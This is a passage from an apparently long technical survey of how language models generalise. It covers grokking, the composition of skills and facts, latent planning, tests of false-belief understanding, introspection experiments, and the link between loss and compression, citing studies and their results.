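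Another account doesn't require weight decay. It concerns the network's features, which are the quantities its inner layers compute from the input. Early in training, the network can fit the examples by combining its random initial features in different proportions, leaving the features almost unchanged. This is quick but often generalises badly. Further training to reduce the remaining loss then slowly changes the features until they suit the task. Theorists call the early phase lazy and the later one rich.

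Modular addition fits this description, since the network ends up with features, the cosines and sines, that it didn't have at the start. So does *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022), which produced grokking on images, language and molecules. According to Varma and colleagues, it did this by starting with very large weights, which tend to keep a network in the lazy phase for longer. But *Omnigrok* attributes the delay to the long time regularisation takes to shrink such weights to a size at which the network generalises, so the experiment doesn't distinguish between the accounts.

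Grokking doesn't always require a change in features. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression, which only adjusts the weights on a fixed set of inputs. They suggest that grokking may be possible in any model whose search for a solution is guided by both error and complexity. Ungrokking is also hard to explain by features alone, because a network that has learned good features has no obvious reason to lose them when some training examples are removed. Efficiency is therefore the better explanation when training includes weight decay. Without weight decay, the feature account has the advantage because it explains what drives the change, while Varma and colleagues have to assume a second, unidentified preference for efficient circuits.

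### Two-step inference

*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) looked for grokking on a task closer to logic. Given "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", a model should infer when Barack's wife was born without writing out the intermediate step. Pretrained language models often learn both facts but still fail to combine them.

The researchers invented 2,000 entities with 20 facts each and trained an eight-layer Transformer from scratch. The training data contained every fact on its own and about seven two-step conclusions per fact, but 5 percent of the facts were not used in any of these conclusions. One test used new combinations of facts that had appeared in other combinations during training, and a second test combined only facts that had appeared on their own.

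The network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, but at that point it got at most 9.2 percent of the first test right. It was almost perfect on that test after about 50 times as many steps. It never improved on the second test, even after two million steps.

Activation patching showed why. In the trained network, the lower layers look up the first fact and find "Michelle", and the upper layers then look up her year of birth. A fact must therefore be stored in the lower layers for use in the first step and again in the upper layers for use in the second. Training does not favour storing the second copy if the fact never comes second in a training example. On the facts from the second test, the network still found the right intermediate entity, but the fact needed for the next step was missing from the upper layers.

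The same network design succeeded at comparing two entities, such as saying which of two people is younger. Here too, some facts appeared in training only on their own, but the network learned to compare the entities they described. Neither lookup depends on the other's result, so the lower layers can retrieve both ages at once and the upper layers only have to compare them. Each fact needs to be stored in only one place, and the network can use it in a comparison even if it has never appeared in one before.

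This partly supports the claim that models learn rules regardless of content. The network that learned composition could apply the rule to thousands of new cases, so it had done more than memorise conclusions. But the rule worked only for facts stored in the right layers, whereas a rule of logic applies to any premises. Wang and colleagues attribute this limit to the Transformer's design, in which different layers can't share what they store. A variant that reused the same weights in different layers did better on the second test.

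Efficiency also explains the timing quite well. With about seven conclusions per fact, a network that memorises everything stores roughly eight items per fact, while the two-step circuit stores at most two. Generalisation should therefore come sooner when the training data contains more conclusions per fact, and it did. With 18 per fact, the network got 96.7 percent of the new combinations right before it had finished fitting the training data, so there was hardly any delay. Increasing the number of facts without changing this ratio did not change the timing.

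In a harder version of the comparison task, the training data left out some people's ages and gave only how they compared with people whose ages were included. To compare two people whose ages were missing, the network had to connect them through two others, as in "Ann is younger than Bo, Bo is younger than Cy, and Cy is younger than Di". It got 99.3 percent right, and its activations showed that it had inferred most of the missing ages. GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, leading models of the time, scored 37.3 percent at best, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing. But these models had to find the relevant facts among thousands in a prompt, whereas the small network had trained on those facts at length.

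A follow-up, *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026), questions whether grokking creates the circuit. It reports that, on familiar kinds of data, networks that haven't grokked follow the same reasoning path as those that have. On this view, grokking connects memorised facts to an existing structure. Wang and colleagues had concluded that their network first linked each question directly to its answer and built the second step later. The follow-up used a Transformer that shares weights between layers, so the two designs may learn differently.

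### Complexity that rises and falls

If a network groks by replacing memorised answers with a simpler rule, its complexity should fall. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, tested this by compressing networks at different points in training. They rounded the weights and simplified the weight matrices as far as they could without changing the loss by more than a fixed amount, then compressed the result with an ordinary file compressor. The size of the compressed file is an upper limit on the Kolmogorov complexity of the simplified weights, which is the length of the shortest program that produces them.

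When training included regularisation, the networks' complexity rose as they memorised and fell as they generalised, on all four arithmetic operations modulo 113. Without regularisation, the networks typically remained complex and never generalised. This agrees with the efficiency account, but it doesn't show that becoming simpler makes a network generalise, because regularisation could cause both changes.

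The result also depends on a good compressor. When DeMoss and colleagues compressed the raw weights, the file size hardly changed during training, because most of the file recorded random detail left over from the start of training. Rounding alone also failed to show the rise and fall for addition and subtraction in networks trained with ordinary weight decay. A flat curve may therefore only mean that the compressor failed to find the structure.

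Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking*, found a similar drop in a 48-layer Transformer that learned arithmetic modulo 97. They sorted each layer's weights into four equal groups by size and estimated how short a program could reproduce the resulting pattern. Shrinking all the weights by the same factor doesn't affect this measure, so the drop isn't just a direct effect of smaller weights. At the end of training, bypassing the attention heads in the middle third of the layers barely reduced accuracy.

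They conclude that simplification drives grokking and that the phenomenon extends to large language models. But their measurements show only that simplification and grokking coincide, and the network they studied, though very deep, learns a single table and is not a language model.

### Grokking in the pretraining of language models

Grokking is harder to detect in language models, which see most of their training text only once. They predict each new passage before they learn from it, so the loss on that passage measures how well they handle unseen text. Performance on seen examples can improve long before performance on unseen ones only when the material recurs, as well-known facts do.

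*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) claims to have found grokking under these conditions in mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of such a model contains several small networks and sends each token to only a few of them. Different groups of training data appeared to go through grokking at different times. The routes that examples took through the model started out random and specific to each example, then became more structured and more alike, even though the training loss had levelled off. This could reflect a switch from memorising examples to using shared methods, but routes can also become more alike for other reasons, such as the model generally getting better at sorting its inputs.

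A stricter test needs examples that the model has not trained on. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) notes that an earlier study of large mixture-of-experts models defined grokking by the training loss alone, with no separate validation set. The 2026 paper instead looks for delayed generalisation in grammar, by testing successive checkpoints on pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". It also cites a 2025 argument that models learn to copy in a grokking-like manner as induction heads form. This resembles grokking mainly in being sudden, since the heads form early in training, while the loss is still falling quickly.

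The small experiments give some reason to expect little visible delay in language models. The delay shrank or vanished when Power and colleagues used more of the table and when Wang and colleagues included more conclusions per fact. Varma and colleagues add that a language model relies on many circuits, which probably differ widely in efficiency and speed of learning, whereas their explanation of the sharp jump in arithmetic requires just two groups of circuits with nothing in between. A language model could therefore replace memorised answers with rules throughout training without a long wait and a sudden jump.

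## Abilities built from other abilities

The network that grokked two-step inference had combined two simpler abilities: looking up one fact, then looking up another about the result. Many of the surprising abilities of language models seem to be higher-order abilities like this, which either combine several simpler ones or deal with thoughts, whether the model's own or someone else's. Training text may contain few or no examples of a given combination, so it isn't obvious how a model could learn it.

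### How combinations could improve with their parts

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, use scaling laws to explain how complex skills emerge, without analysing how training works. They model skills and pieces of text as the two sides of a random graph. Each text is linked to the $k$ skills a reader needs to understand it, and they assume these skills are drawn at random. For instance, a reader of "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence" has to work out who "they" are, which takes pronoun resolution, an understanding of "because", and some knowledge of councils and demonstrations.

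Arora and Goyal measure a model's competence at a skill by its success rate on multiple-choice questions about texts that require the skill to understand. For a pair of skills, they use questions about texts that require both. Their main assumption is that errors on these questions track the excess loss, which is the part of the loss above the minimum set by the unpredictability of language. Under the scaling law they use, training a model with ten times as many weights on ten times as much data roughly halves the excess loss.

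A model can make fewer errors overall without improving on every skill, because the remaining errors could be concentrated in texts that need the same few skills. The random links between skills and texts limit this concentration. Arora and Goyal prove a bound of the form "at least 80 percent of skills fail on at most 16 percent of their texts", which holds wherever the errors fall.

Joining texts extends the bound to combinations of skills. Suppose a model fails on 10 percent of texts, and a model ten times as large fails on 5 percent. If the texts are joined in random pairs, and a joined text counts as a failure when the larger model fails on either half, then at most 10 percent of the joined texts fail. This is the smaller model's failure rate on single texts. Each joined text needs $2k$ random skills, or equivalently $k$ random pairs. The smaller model's bound for single skills therefore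 holds for pairs of skills in the larger model. Another tenfold increase extends it to sets of four, and another to sets of eight.

Most of those sets can't have occurred in training. Ten thousand skills form about 400 trillion sets of four. If a corpus had 50 billion texts and each needed eight skills, it would cover at most 3.5 trillion of these sets, less than 1 percent. A model competent at even a tenth of the sets must therefore be able to handle many it has never seen.

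However, the theory assumes much of what it seems to explain. If most new texts need unseen combinations, a falling loss on new texts already means the model is handling unseen combinations better. Arora and Goyal restate this in terms of skills, but they don't say what happens inside the model. Skills also aren't combined at random in real texts. Legal vocabulary tends to occur with conditional reasoning, for example, so a model could do well on common combinations and badly on unusual ones.

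Arora and Goyal expect competence to rise gradually, which they call slow emergence. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) derives a sharper onset from a different random graph, in which skills have links to one another and a model can combine any skills that a path connects. Graphs like this change suddenly when the average number of links per skill, $d$, passes 1. Below that point there are only small clusters, and above it one large cluster contains a share $\gamma$ of all skills, where

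$$\gamma = 1 - e^{-d\gamma}$$

The chance that four given skills all belong to the large cluster is $\gamma^4$, which is practically zero up to $d = 1$, then rises to 12 percent at $d = 1.5$, 40 percent at $d = 2$ and 78 percent at $d = 3$. Accuracy on a task that mixes skills from several levels is an average of several such curves, so it rises more smoothly. The two theories differ on abruptness because they are based on different assumptions about what it takes to combine skills, and neither comes with a test of its assumption on a real model.

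### Asking for combinations that nobody has written

In *Skill-Mix*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) designed a test around the counting argument. They chose 101 language skills that have a Wikipedia entry or listing and 100 fairly rare topics, then asked chatbots for a short text that combined $k$ random skills on a random topic. In one example, a chatbot had to write at most two sentences about sewing that illustrated a metaphor, a red herring and modus ponens (inferring "B" from "A" and "if A then B"). The answer compared needles to keys for crafting melodies, then turned to birdsong. It earned points for the metaphor and the red herring but not for modus ponens, because it included an "if-then" sentence but neither the second premise nor the conclusion.

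A text earns one point for each skill it shows, and one point each for staying on topic, making sense and having at most $k-1$ sentences. Models had three attempts at each combination, and the best one counted. The table gives the results with GPT-4 as the grader. A text gets full marks if it earns every point. The other figure is the average share of skills shown, provided that the text met the other three conditions.

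| Model | 2 skills: full marks | 2 skills: share shown | 3 skills: full marks | 3 skills: share shown | 4 skills: full marks | 4 skills: share shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5% | 37% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 23% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 22% | 45% | 5% | 37% | 2% | 45% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 28% | 62% | 2% | 46% | 0% | 44% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 53% | 75% | 20% | 59% | 8% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 94% | 96% | 68% | 88% | 52% | 88% |

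With three skills, the share of skills that the LLaMA-2 models show rises steadily with size, from 25 to 46 percent. The models rarely earn full marks at any size, so this is another case in which a strict metric hides gradual progress.

To find out whether GPT-4 was producing new combinations, Yu and colleagues estimated how many had ever appeared in a training corpus. If skills occur independently, the share of combinations that appear anywhere is at most

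$$p_s^{\,k}\; p_t\; L$$

Here $p_s$ is the average frequency of a skill, $p_t$ that of a topic, and $L$ the number of sentences in the corpus. They removed the 17 most common skills and estimated that $p_s \le 0.0144$, $p_t \le 0.0022$ and $L \le 5 \times 10^{10}$. With these values, the limit is 7 percent for five skills and 0.1 percent for six. For four skills it exceeds 100 percent, so the argument gives no useful limit in that case.

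On these rarer skills, with no credit for naming a skill in the text, GPT-4 got full marks for 12 percent of five-skill combinations and 8 percent of six-skill ones. Even if it had succeeded on every five-skill combination in the corpus, at least 5 of those 12 percentage points would come from combinations that weren't in it. With six skills, practically all its successes would be on combinations missing from the corpus.

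The six-skill result is much more robust than the five-skill one. Yu and colleagues based their estimates on RedPajama, an open collection of text, because GPT-4's training data is secret. If that data were ten times as large, the limit for five skills would be 70 percent, too high to prove anything, but the limit for six would still be only 1 percent. The samples are small, though. Removing the common skills would leave roughly 30 of the original 100 six-skill combinations, so 8 percent amounts to two or three successes. Yu and colleagues also checked independence only between pairs of skills.

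Grading is another weakness. When LLaMA-2-70B graded its own two-skill texts, it gave full marks to 90 percent of combinations, while GPT-4 gave full marks to only 28 percent of them. Human graders' marks differed more from one another than their average differed from GPT-4's. A new combination may also take less skill than it seems, because a writer can put most of the skills side by side without making them interact. A mathematical problem is a stricter test, because each step has to use the result of the previous one.

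### Matching pieces of training problems

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested language models on three multi-step tasks: multiplying long numbers, solving logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and choosing numbers from a list to get the highest sum without using two adjacent numbers. They drew each solution as a graph in which every node is an intermediate result. GPT-4 got 59 percent of three-digit multiplications right, and accuracy on all three tasks fell to nearly zero as the problems got larger.

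They then finetuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples included every step of the working. To see whether it would grok, they kept training long after its accuracy had levelled off. This cost $50,000 for the version trained without working and $40,000 for the version trained with it, and neither improved on larger problems.

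Dziri and colleagues conclude that the models match pieces of a problem to pieces from their training data. Partial computations from problems a model solved had appeared in its training data much more often than those from problems it got wrong. When the models multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit number, a size absent from training, 82.3 percent of their correct answers came after intermediate steps that contained a mistake. The models also learned shortcuts, such as computing the last digit of the product from the last digits of the two numbers.

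The correlation with training data is weaker evidence than the correct answers reached through faulty steps. A model that followed the rule imperfectly would also show some of this correlation, because easy problems have simpler partial computations, which recur more often in the training data. But such a model should not reach the right answer so often after a mistake.

They also argue from probability that long computations must fail. Suppose the model makes a mistake at each step with probability $\varepsilon$ and recovers from an earlier mistake with probability $c$. Its chance $s_n$ of being right after $n$ steps follows

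$$s_n = (1-\varepsilon)\,s_{n-1} + c\,(1-s_{n-1}) \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{c}{c+\varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $c = 0.0001$, the success rate eventually falls to 1 percent. Dziri and colleagues assume that $c$ is tiny because a wrong intermediate result leads to the right one only by luck. A model that checks its work doesn't depend on luck, and with the same error rate and $c = 0.2$, its success rate would level off at 95 percent.

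The most important difference in later models is probably that they train on rewards for correct answers and can go back over what they have written. Qwen3 models trained this way on proofs with made-up words handled somewhat deeper proofs than they had trained on, whereas GPT-3 had failed as soon as problems were larger than those in its training data. This success refutes the prediction that errors must ruin every long computation, but not the matching account, because later models could still rely on familiar patterns for individual steps.

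### Two-step questions without written steps

The simplest test of whether a model can combine facts internally is to have it answer a question such as "When was Zinedine's closest friend born?" immediately, without writing out steps. The question doesn't name the friend, so combining facts here means recalling who the friend is and when that person was born. Pretrained models answer some of these questions correctly, but they may have seen the two facts together in training or learned the answer directly.

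*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) taught models invented facts, so that they couldn't have read the combined answer in any text. Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o failed to combine two invented facts but could succeed when one fact was invented and the other came from ordinary text. Their success is good evidence that pretrained models can combine facts without writing out the steps, though their failure with two invented facts shows that knowing both facts isn't enough.

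To find out what is missing, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) invented 100,000 people for *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthday and an employer, plus one friend and one enemy. They trained small GPT-2 models on biographies of everyone, along with passages that combined two facts about people in only one of two groups. They then finetuned the models on two-step questions about some of that group and tested them on the rest.

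Without the combined passages, the models got up to 97 percent of single facts right but only about 1 percent of two-step questions. With the best mixture of passages, the score on two-step questions rose to 76 percent for people in the first group and stayed at 1 percent for the second. Passages that always named the friend did not help by themselves. A model reading "X's friend Y was born in May" can predict the month from Y's name, without recalling Y internally. Passages that left the name out raised the score to 54 percent in ordinary language and 71 percent in a structured format.

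Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models learned associations for particular people rather than a reusable way to combine facts. The grokking experiments suggest instead that the layers that perform the second step had no copy of the facts about the second group. This would also explain why the models scored only 1 to 2 percent on three-step questions, even for the first group. It fits their success with one ordinary fact too, because well-known facts occur in many combinations. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) further supports this interpretation, reporting that two-step inference generalises robustly with a looped architecture, which aligns the representations in different layers.

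Size alone did not help, as two-step accuracy for the second group was 1 percent with 124, 354 and 774 million weights. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small models on questions of two to four steps and found that the number of layers needed grew linearly with the number of steps, while the training data needed grew exponentially. Starting with easier questions reduced the amount of data but did not eliminate the problem. *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning* (2025) finds that a given collection of facts has a best model size, which increases in proportion to a measure of how hard the collection is to search.

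All these models had to recall the facts from their weights. Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, put the facts in the prompt instead. Three sentences each give a person's birth year, three more each say that another person was born in the same year as one of the first three, and the question asks for the birth year of one of these other people. The prompt is about 100 tokens long, and guessing among the three years scores 33.3 percent. Allen-Zhu's models had 1.3 to 8 billion weights and had trained on a trillion tokens, and each of the largest cost about $100,000 to train.

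The models were nearly perfect when the prompt stated the answer directly. On the two-step question, every model scored within 5 points of guessing except the Transformers with 8 billion weights, which reached about 50 percent, as a model would if it ruled out one of the three years and guessed between the other two. This advantage mostly vanished when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the sentences. Three sizes are too few to tell whether the result is the start of an abrupt rise or a slow one. Allen-Zhu recommends including reasoning examples early in pretraining, which agrees with the finding of Karmim and colleagues that exposure matters.

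Evidence for a threshold at larger sizes is weak. Steele and Katz (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models*, estimate one at about 50 billion active weights (the weights a model uses for each token). They call this estimate highly speculative. It depends on a single result from other research, for a model with 70 billion weights, while the largest model they tested had about 13 billion active weights. They also tested each model on only 15 multi-step problems. LLaMA-3 with 8 billion weights solved 5 of them and the older LLaMA-2 with 13 billion solved 1, so the quality of training evidently mattered too.

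### Planning a rhyme

A model that produces one token at a time could still work toward a word it has already chosen. Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the best-known example. The model was completing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Its activations at the line break represented "rabbit", which then ended the second line. When the researchers suppressed this representation, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead.

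Activations at the line break may only record the sound of the line just finished, so a probe could identify the rhyme even if the model had planned nothing. Changing the activations is a better test. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if an internal representation causes a specific later word and also shapes the words that lead up to it. For example, a model that is about to write "accountant" has to write "an" before it instead of "a".

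In Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, the ability to plan for a later word increased with size. Models that planned had features for the later word, and those features caused them to write "an". The models with 4 and 8 billion weights were less successful but had the beginnings of this mechanism. On couplets, the models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom planned far enough ahead to build the line around it.

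Probe results also suggest a gradual rise. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) uses 1,200 couplets to compare probe accuracy at the line break with accuracy at the first word of the new line. The largest gap grew from 0.11 in Gemma-3 with 1 billion weights to 0.38 with 27 billion. If the line break held only a general record of the text so far, probes should do about as well at the next position.

Size isn't the only influence, however. *What's the plan?* (2026) found that Gemma2 9B has a feature for words rhyming with "night" that switches on at the end of a couplet's first line, where the model needs a rhyme, but not at the end of the second. Changing the activations at the first line break could change the rhyme. In Llama 3.1 8B, which is almost as large, the corresponding feature stays off at line breaks, and the same intervention doesn't change the rhyme. A model therefore doesn't need a plan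 at the line break to write rhymes.

### Inferring what others believe

Psychologists use stories in which someone is mistaken to test whether children understand other people's beliefs. In one, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate", and a girl who has never looked inside reads the label. A child who understands false beliefs will say that the girl expects chocolate. In a study published in 2024, the psychologist Michal Kosinski gave language models 40 such tasks. Each task had eight versions, including ones in which the person knows the truth, and a model had to get all eight right to solve the task. The earliest models solved none of the tasks, GPT-3.5 solved 20 percent, and GPT-4 solved 75 percent, about as many as six-year-olds.

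The rise may look steeper than it was because models had to get all eight versions right. If errors were independent, scores of 20 and 75 percent would correspond to 82 and 96 percent on single versions. OpenAI hasn't published the sizes of these models, which also differ in training, so the scores show improvement from one generation to the next but don't establish that the ability appears abruptly with scale.

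Tomer Ullman, another psychologist, raised the main objection in 2023 by making small changes to the stories. He put the popcorn in a transparent bag, so the girl could see it, and GPT-3.5 still answered that she would expect chocolate. The model had apparently learned how such stories usually end, much as BERT had learned the statistical cues in SimpleLogic. Kosinski's matched versions guard against some shortcuts of this kind, but a model could pass them and still fail on a change they don't include. GPT-3.5's failure also doesn't show whether later models would fail.

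### Reporting on internal states

A model can describe its thoughts fluently because people do so throughout its training text. Researchers have to control the model's actual state to find out whether its reports depend on that state. In experiments published in 2025, Anthropic's Jack Lindsey found directions in the activations of Claude models that represented particular concepts, such as text in capital letters. He added one of these directions to the activations while the model was answering an unrelated prompt and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and named the concept in about 20 percent of trials when the direction was added at the best layer and strength. It almost never reported an injected thought when nothing had been added.

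Adding a concept to a model's activations makes the model more likely to mention it, so naming the concept isn't convincing evidence of introspection by itself. The stronger evidence is that the model sometimes wrote that it had noticed something before it wrote any word related to the concept, so it could not have inferred this from its own output. A simple mechanism that detects unusual activations could still produce the claim of noticing something, and the added concept could determine what the model names. The answer would then really depend on an internal state, but the ability would be much narrower than human introspection.

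Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, did best. Among the other models, more capable ones did not consistently do better, and training after pretraining had a large effect. Because the model sizes are unpublished, the results show only that some large models have the ability, and that it is unreliable.

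## Prediction as compression

Language models gain most of the abilities described so far from training that lowers their loss on text. The loss also measures compression, because it equals the average number of bits per token in a compressed copy of the text if the sender and receiver both have the model. This link between loss and compression is the first and most secure step in the argument that joins the three claims.

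### From probabilities to code lengths

To send symbols in binary, a sender gives each symbol a codeword. No codeword may be the beginning of another, or the receiver couldn't tell where one ends. A codeword of length $\ell$ therefore uses up every string that starts with it, which is a share $2^{-\ell}$ of all strings. These shares can't add up to more than 1:

$$\sum_x 2^{-\ell(x)} \le 1$$

Short codewords are scarce, so the sender should reserve them for common symbols. The average length is lowest when each symbol's share of the code space equals its probability $p$, which gives a codeword length of $\ell = -\log_2 p$. Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that no code can have a shorter average length.

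These ideal lengths are usually fractions. A symbol with probability 0.8 should take 0.32 bits, and no codeword is that short. Arithmetic coding solves this by turning the whole message into a single number. Suppose the message is BAC, in an alphabet of A, B and C. The model first gives the three letters probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. After B, it gives them 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and after BA, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The encoder divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the letters in proportion to their first probabilities, keeps the part for the actual letter, and divides that part using the probabilities for the next letter, and so on through the message.

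| Letter | Probability | Loss in bits | Remaining interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.3 | 1.74 | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.3 |
| A | 0.6 | 0.74 | 0.5 to 0.68 | 0.18 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.536 to 0.68 | 0.144 |

The final width is the product of the three probabilities, and $-\log_2 0.144 = 2.8$ bits is the sum of the three losses. To identify this interval, the encoder sends the four bits 1001, because every binary fraction that starts with those digits lies between 0.5625 and 0.625, inside the interval. The receiver runs the same model and draws the same intervals. The number falls between 0.5 and 0.8, so the first letter is B, and two more divisions give A and then C.

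Rounding to whole bits adds less than two bits to the message, however long it is. For a long text, the compressed file's size is therefore nearly equal to the total loss.

### Chinchilla as a file compressor

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling is Compression*, used arithmetic coding with Chinchilla, a family of language models trained on text, to compress a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, small greyscale image patches and recorded speech. They fed the data to the models in pieces of 2,048 bytes, while the standard compressors could use the whole file at once. The table gives the compressed size as a share of the original, excluding the size of the model.

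| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3% | 70.7% | 36.4% |
| LZMA2 | 23.0% | 57.9% | 29.9% |
| PNG, an image format | 42.9% | 58.5% | 32.2% |
| FLAC, an audio format | 89.5% | 61.9% | 30.9% |
| Transformer with 3.2 million weights, trained on Wikipedia | 17.0% | 215.8% | 228.2% |
| Chinchilla, 1 billion weights | 11.3% | 62.2% | 24.9% |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion weights | 8.3% | 48.0% | 21.0% |

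In the paper's abstract, the largest model compresses images to 43.4 percent of their original size and speech to 16.4 percent. Both figures are 4.6 points lower than those in the table, but the model compresses better than the standard formats by either set.

Chinchilla's training text contained hardly any images or sound, so the model must have learned most of the regularities from the earlier part of each piece. The small Transformer could not do this, and its encoded images were more than twice the size of the originals. The text result is less impressive because Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia and may have contained many of these articles.

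A receiver needs the model to decompress the file. At two bytes per weight, 70 billion weights take 140 GB. The gigabyte of text shrinks to 83 MB, so the total is

$$140\text{ GB} + 0.083\text{ GB} = 140.083\text{ GB}$$

or about 14,008 percent of the original. If Chinchilla compressed further text equally well, it would save 14.7 GB per 100 GB compared with LZMA2, and would make up for its own size after about 950 GB.

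Small models do much better than large ones when their weights count toward the compressed size. By this measure, the Transformer with 3.2 million weights compressed the text to 17.7 percent of its original size, well below LZMA2's figure, although it had trained on the first tenth of the file. For each amount of data, Delétang and colleagues found a best model size, beyond which extra weights added more to the total than they saved through better compression.

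### Two ways to charge for the model

Adding the size of the weights to the size of the compressed data gives the length of a two-part code, the sum $L(M) + L(D \mid M)$ from the first section. This length depends on how the model is encoded. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) points out that the same model can have a short description in one code and a very long one in another. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) proves that some two-part codes match any other to within a constant, but only if their models can express every possible computation. The 140 GB figure for Chinchilla's weights assumes two bytes per weight, which is just a convenient choice, so it is an upper limit on the model's description length, and the true figure could be far lower.

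An online code avoids writing down the weights at all. The sender and the receiver start with the same untrained network, training program and seed. The sender encodes the first batch of data with the untrained network, and the receiver decodes it. Both then train their copies on that batch and use the improved network for the next one. If $p_{i-1}$ is the network after training on the first $i-1$ batches, the total length is

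$$L_{\text{online}}(D) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 p_{i-1}(x_i)$$

where $x_i$ is the $i$-th batch. At the end, the receiver has the data and can rebuild the trained network, although nobody has sent a single weight. A language model in training likewise predicts each new batch before it learns from it, so the sum of its losses over a first pass through the data is the length of an online code. Later passes don't count, because a receiver who still lacked the text could not have trained on it.

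Suppose a model with 70 billion weights trains once on a trillion tokens, or about 4 TB of text. Its loss averages 3.2 bits per token during training, and the finished model's loss on the same text is 3.0 bits per token. The two-part code takes 375 GB for the data and 140 GB for the weights, a total of 515 GB, or 13 percent of the original size. The online code takes 400 GB, or 10 percent. LZMA2 would need 920 GB if it compressed this text at the same rate as Wikipedia. With either code, the model compresses its training data, though it would be impractical for storing a single gigabyte.

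Online compressors also do well. *Know Your Limits* reports that Transformer-based methods reach 0.85 bits per byte on Wikipedia text, versus 2.58 for gzip. It cites work by Fabrice Bellard, whose compressor trains only on the data it is compressing, according to Delétang and colleagues.

The same kind of network can shorten a message under an online code and lengthen it under a two-part code. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, considered a sender who transmits the labels of 50,000 photographs to someone who already has the photographs. With ten equally likely labels, this takes 166,000 bits without a model. An online code took 45,300 bits, using a network that classified 93.3 percent of new photographs correctly. The two-part code must also send the network, and writing out one of similar accuracy in full takes over 428 million bits, which makes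 the message more than 2,500 times as long as it is without a model. For the labels of handwritten digits, the online code reduced the message from 199,000 bits to 4,100.

Such networks can also fit random labels perfectly. Blier and Ollivier note that this does not compress the labels, because there is no regularity to exploit. In an online code, every new random label is as unpredictable as the last, however well the network remembers the earlier ones. A network therefore shortens an online code only by learning what carries over to new data.

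In the example, the online code is 25 GB longer than the code for the same text under the finished model. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses this difference to estimate the model's own description length, and describes it as the area between the loss curve and the final loss. This interpretation needs a proof, because the bits of the online code encode only the data, not the weights.

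In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove that, for networks that fit their training labels almost perfectly, the difference is on average at least as large as the description length of the trained weights. This length is measured in a code adapted to the weights that the training procedure tends to produce. In experiments with image classifiers, the difference also correlated at over 0.9 with how much worse the networks did on new images than on training images. Language models never fit ordinary text almost perfectly, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

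### Compression and benchmark scores

If compression leads to understanding, better compressors should also be more capable. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, tested this with 31 models and 12 benchmarks covering general knowledge, coding and mathematics. For each area they collected roughly 100 million characters of recent web pages, code or mathematical papers, which the models were unlikely to have trained on. They compared the number of bits each model needed per character with its average benchmark score. The correlation was about −0.95 in each area, negative because better models need fewer bits, and −0.93 overall. A straight line predicted the overall scores with a typical error of about 3 points.

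Bits per character measures only $L(D \mid M)$, so the study shows that models with a lower loss on relevant text get higher scores, but not whether they have a shorter total description. Model size could explain much of the correlation. As *Information Capacity* (2025) notes, larger models usually predict text better but need more computation. They usually do better on benchmarks too. Comparing models of equal size and training computation would be more informative. The models are also not independent of one another. Only 19 were general-purpose models tested in all three areas, and these came from nine families.

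Other choices probably strengthened the correlation. Huang and colleagues left three Qwen models out of the mathematics fit because these models gave unusually high probabilities to the benchmark questions, which suggests that they had been trained on those questions. The exclusion is reasonable, but the models' high scores also show that benchmark results can improve without better compression. The correlation was much weaker when the text didn't match the benchmarks, for example when they compared general knowledge with compression of program code. The study also didn't include poorly trained models, or models with further training on instructions and conversations. Such training improves a model's answers, but its goal is no longer to predict arbitrary text.

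Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, repeated the coding comparison with newer models and found no clear correlation. This was partly because of how the models formatted their answers. On one benchmark, the grading program could extract nothing from 136 of one model's answers, but after brief training on formatting, it failed on only one. After giving every model this training and testing a wider range of programming tasks, they found a correlation of −0.956 between bits per character and the logarithm of the score. They suggest that the linear relationship found earlier was a short segment of this logarithmic curve.

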